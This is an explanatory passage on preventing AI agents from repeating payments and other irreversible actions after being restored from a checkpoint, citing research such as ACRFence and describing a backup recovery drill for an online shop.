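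Ordinary software prevents duplicate orders with an idempotency key, a unique reference sent with each request. If an airline receives the same key twice, it returns the first booking and doesn't charge again. This works because a conventional program repeats its request exactly. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may generate a new key, in which case the airline treats it as a new order. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't reliably help, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

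Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated keys. An agent restored from a checkpoint paid twice in all ten trials, while an agent that wasn't restored never did. They used one model and placed each checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows the problem is real but doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. They also found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. In one framework, users reported jobs that ran twice and emails that were sent again.

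The simplest fix is to keep the model from handling the key. The principal's own code can create one key for each intended payment and save it outside the checkpoint before the request goes out. The key should identify the payment's purpose. If the code calculated it from only the recipient and the amount, a $40 payment to the transcription service in May would look like a repeat of April's. A key for "transcription, May 2027" avoids that.

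For services that don't accept idempotency keys, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. After the agent is restored to an earlier state, a second language model compares each new call with the record. If the agent requests the same payment under a new reference, ACRFence returns the saved result and sends nothing to the bank. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the call, shows what happened earlier and requires an explicit decision to start a separate line of work.

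The record also covers single-use approvals. A restored agent may still hold one it used before the crash. In two trials, a service that checked only the signature accepted the used approval again, while a service with its own list of used approvals refused it. So whatever marks an approval as used has to be stored where restoring the agent can't change it.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence yet, and its second model could make mistakes. If the manager does want two tickets at $400, the model might treat the second purchase as a repeat and return the first booking. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, tests how five frameworks resume and offers a repair for the component that saves checkpoints. It also describes Crab, which gives a restored agent the saved responses to its finished actions so that it doesn't repeat them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes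 other recent systems, including DeltaBox, which rolls back files and running programs, and AgentRewind, which restores the agent's context together with the environment it works in, but neither of these can undo a booking in an airline's system.

### A recovery drill

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete, or locked behind a password that has changed. The online shop can test its backup with a drill on a copy of its system. The developer saves the delivery notes, has the agent remove the column, then places ten test orders and corrects the address on an old one. The owner must then restore the notes using the written instructions and her own login. The limits in the table are examples.

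| Criterion | How to check it | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is gone | Compare every note with the copy saved beforehand | All the notes match |
| Later work is still there | Look for the ten new orders and the corrected address | All eleven are present |
| Recovery is fast enough | Time it from the first error to a working shop | Under two hours |
| The person has the authority | Watch which logins she needs | She needs no help from the developer, the agent or the hosting company |

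The shop has to meet every criterion. Restoring last night's whole backup would meet the first but not the second. The time limit should come from a real deadline, such as the courier's afternoon collection, when the notes are needed. The shop should test with a copy of realistic size, because a small one restores faster than the full database.

Other commitments need their own drills. The manager's company could have its agent reserve and cancel a refundable hotel room, then check how long the refund takes. In a test system, the developer can check for repeated payments by stopping the agent just after a purchase, restoring it from its checkpoint and counting the payments.

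The shop should repeat the drill whenever it changes the database, the backups or anyone's access. If a drill fails, the agent should lose permission to make that kind of change alone until the shop has fixed the problem and passed the drill.
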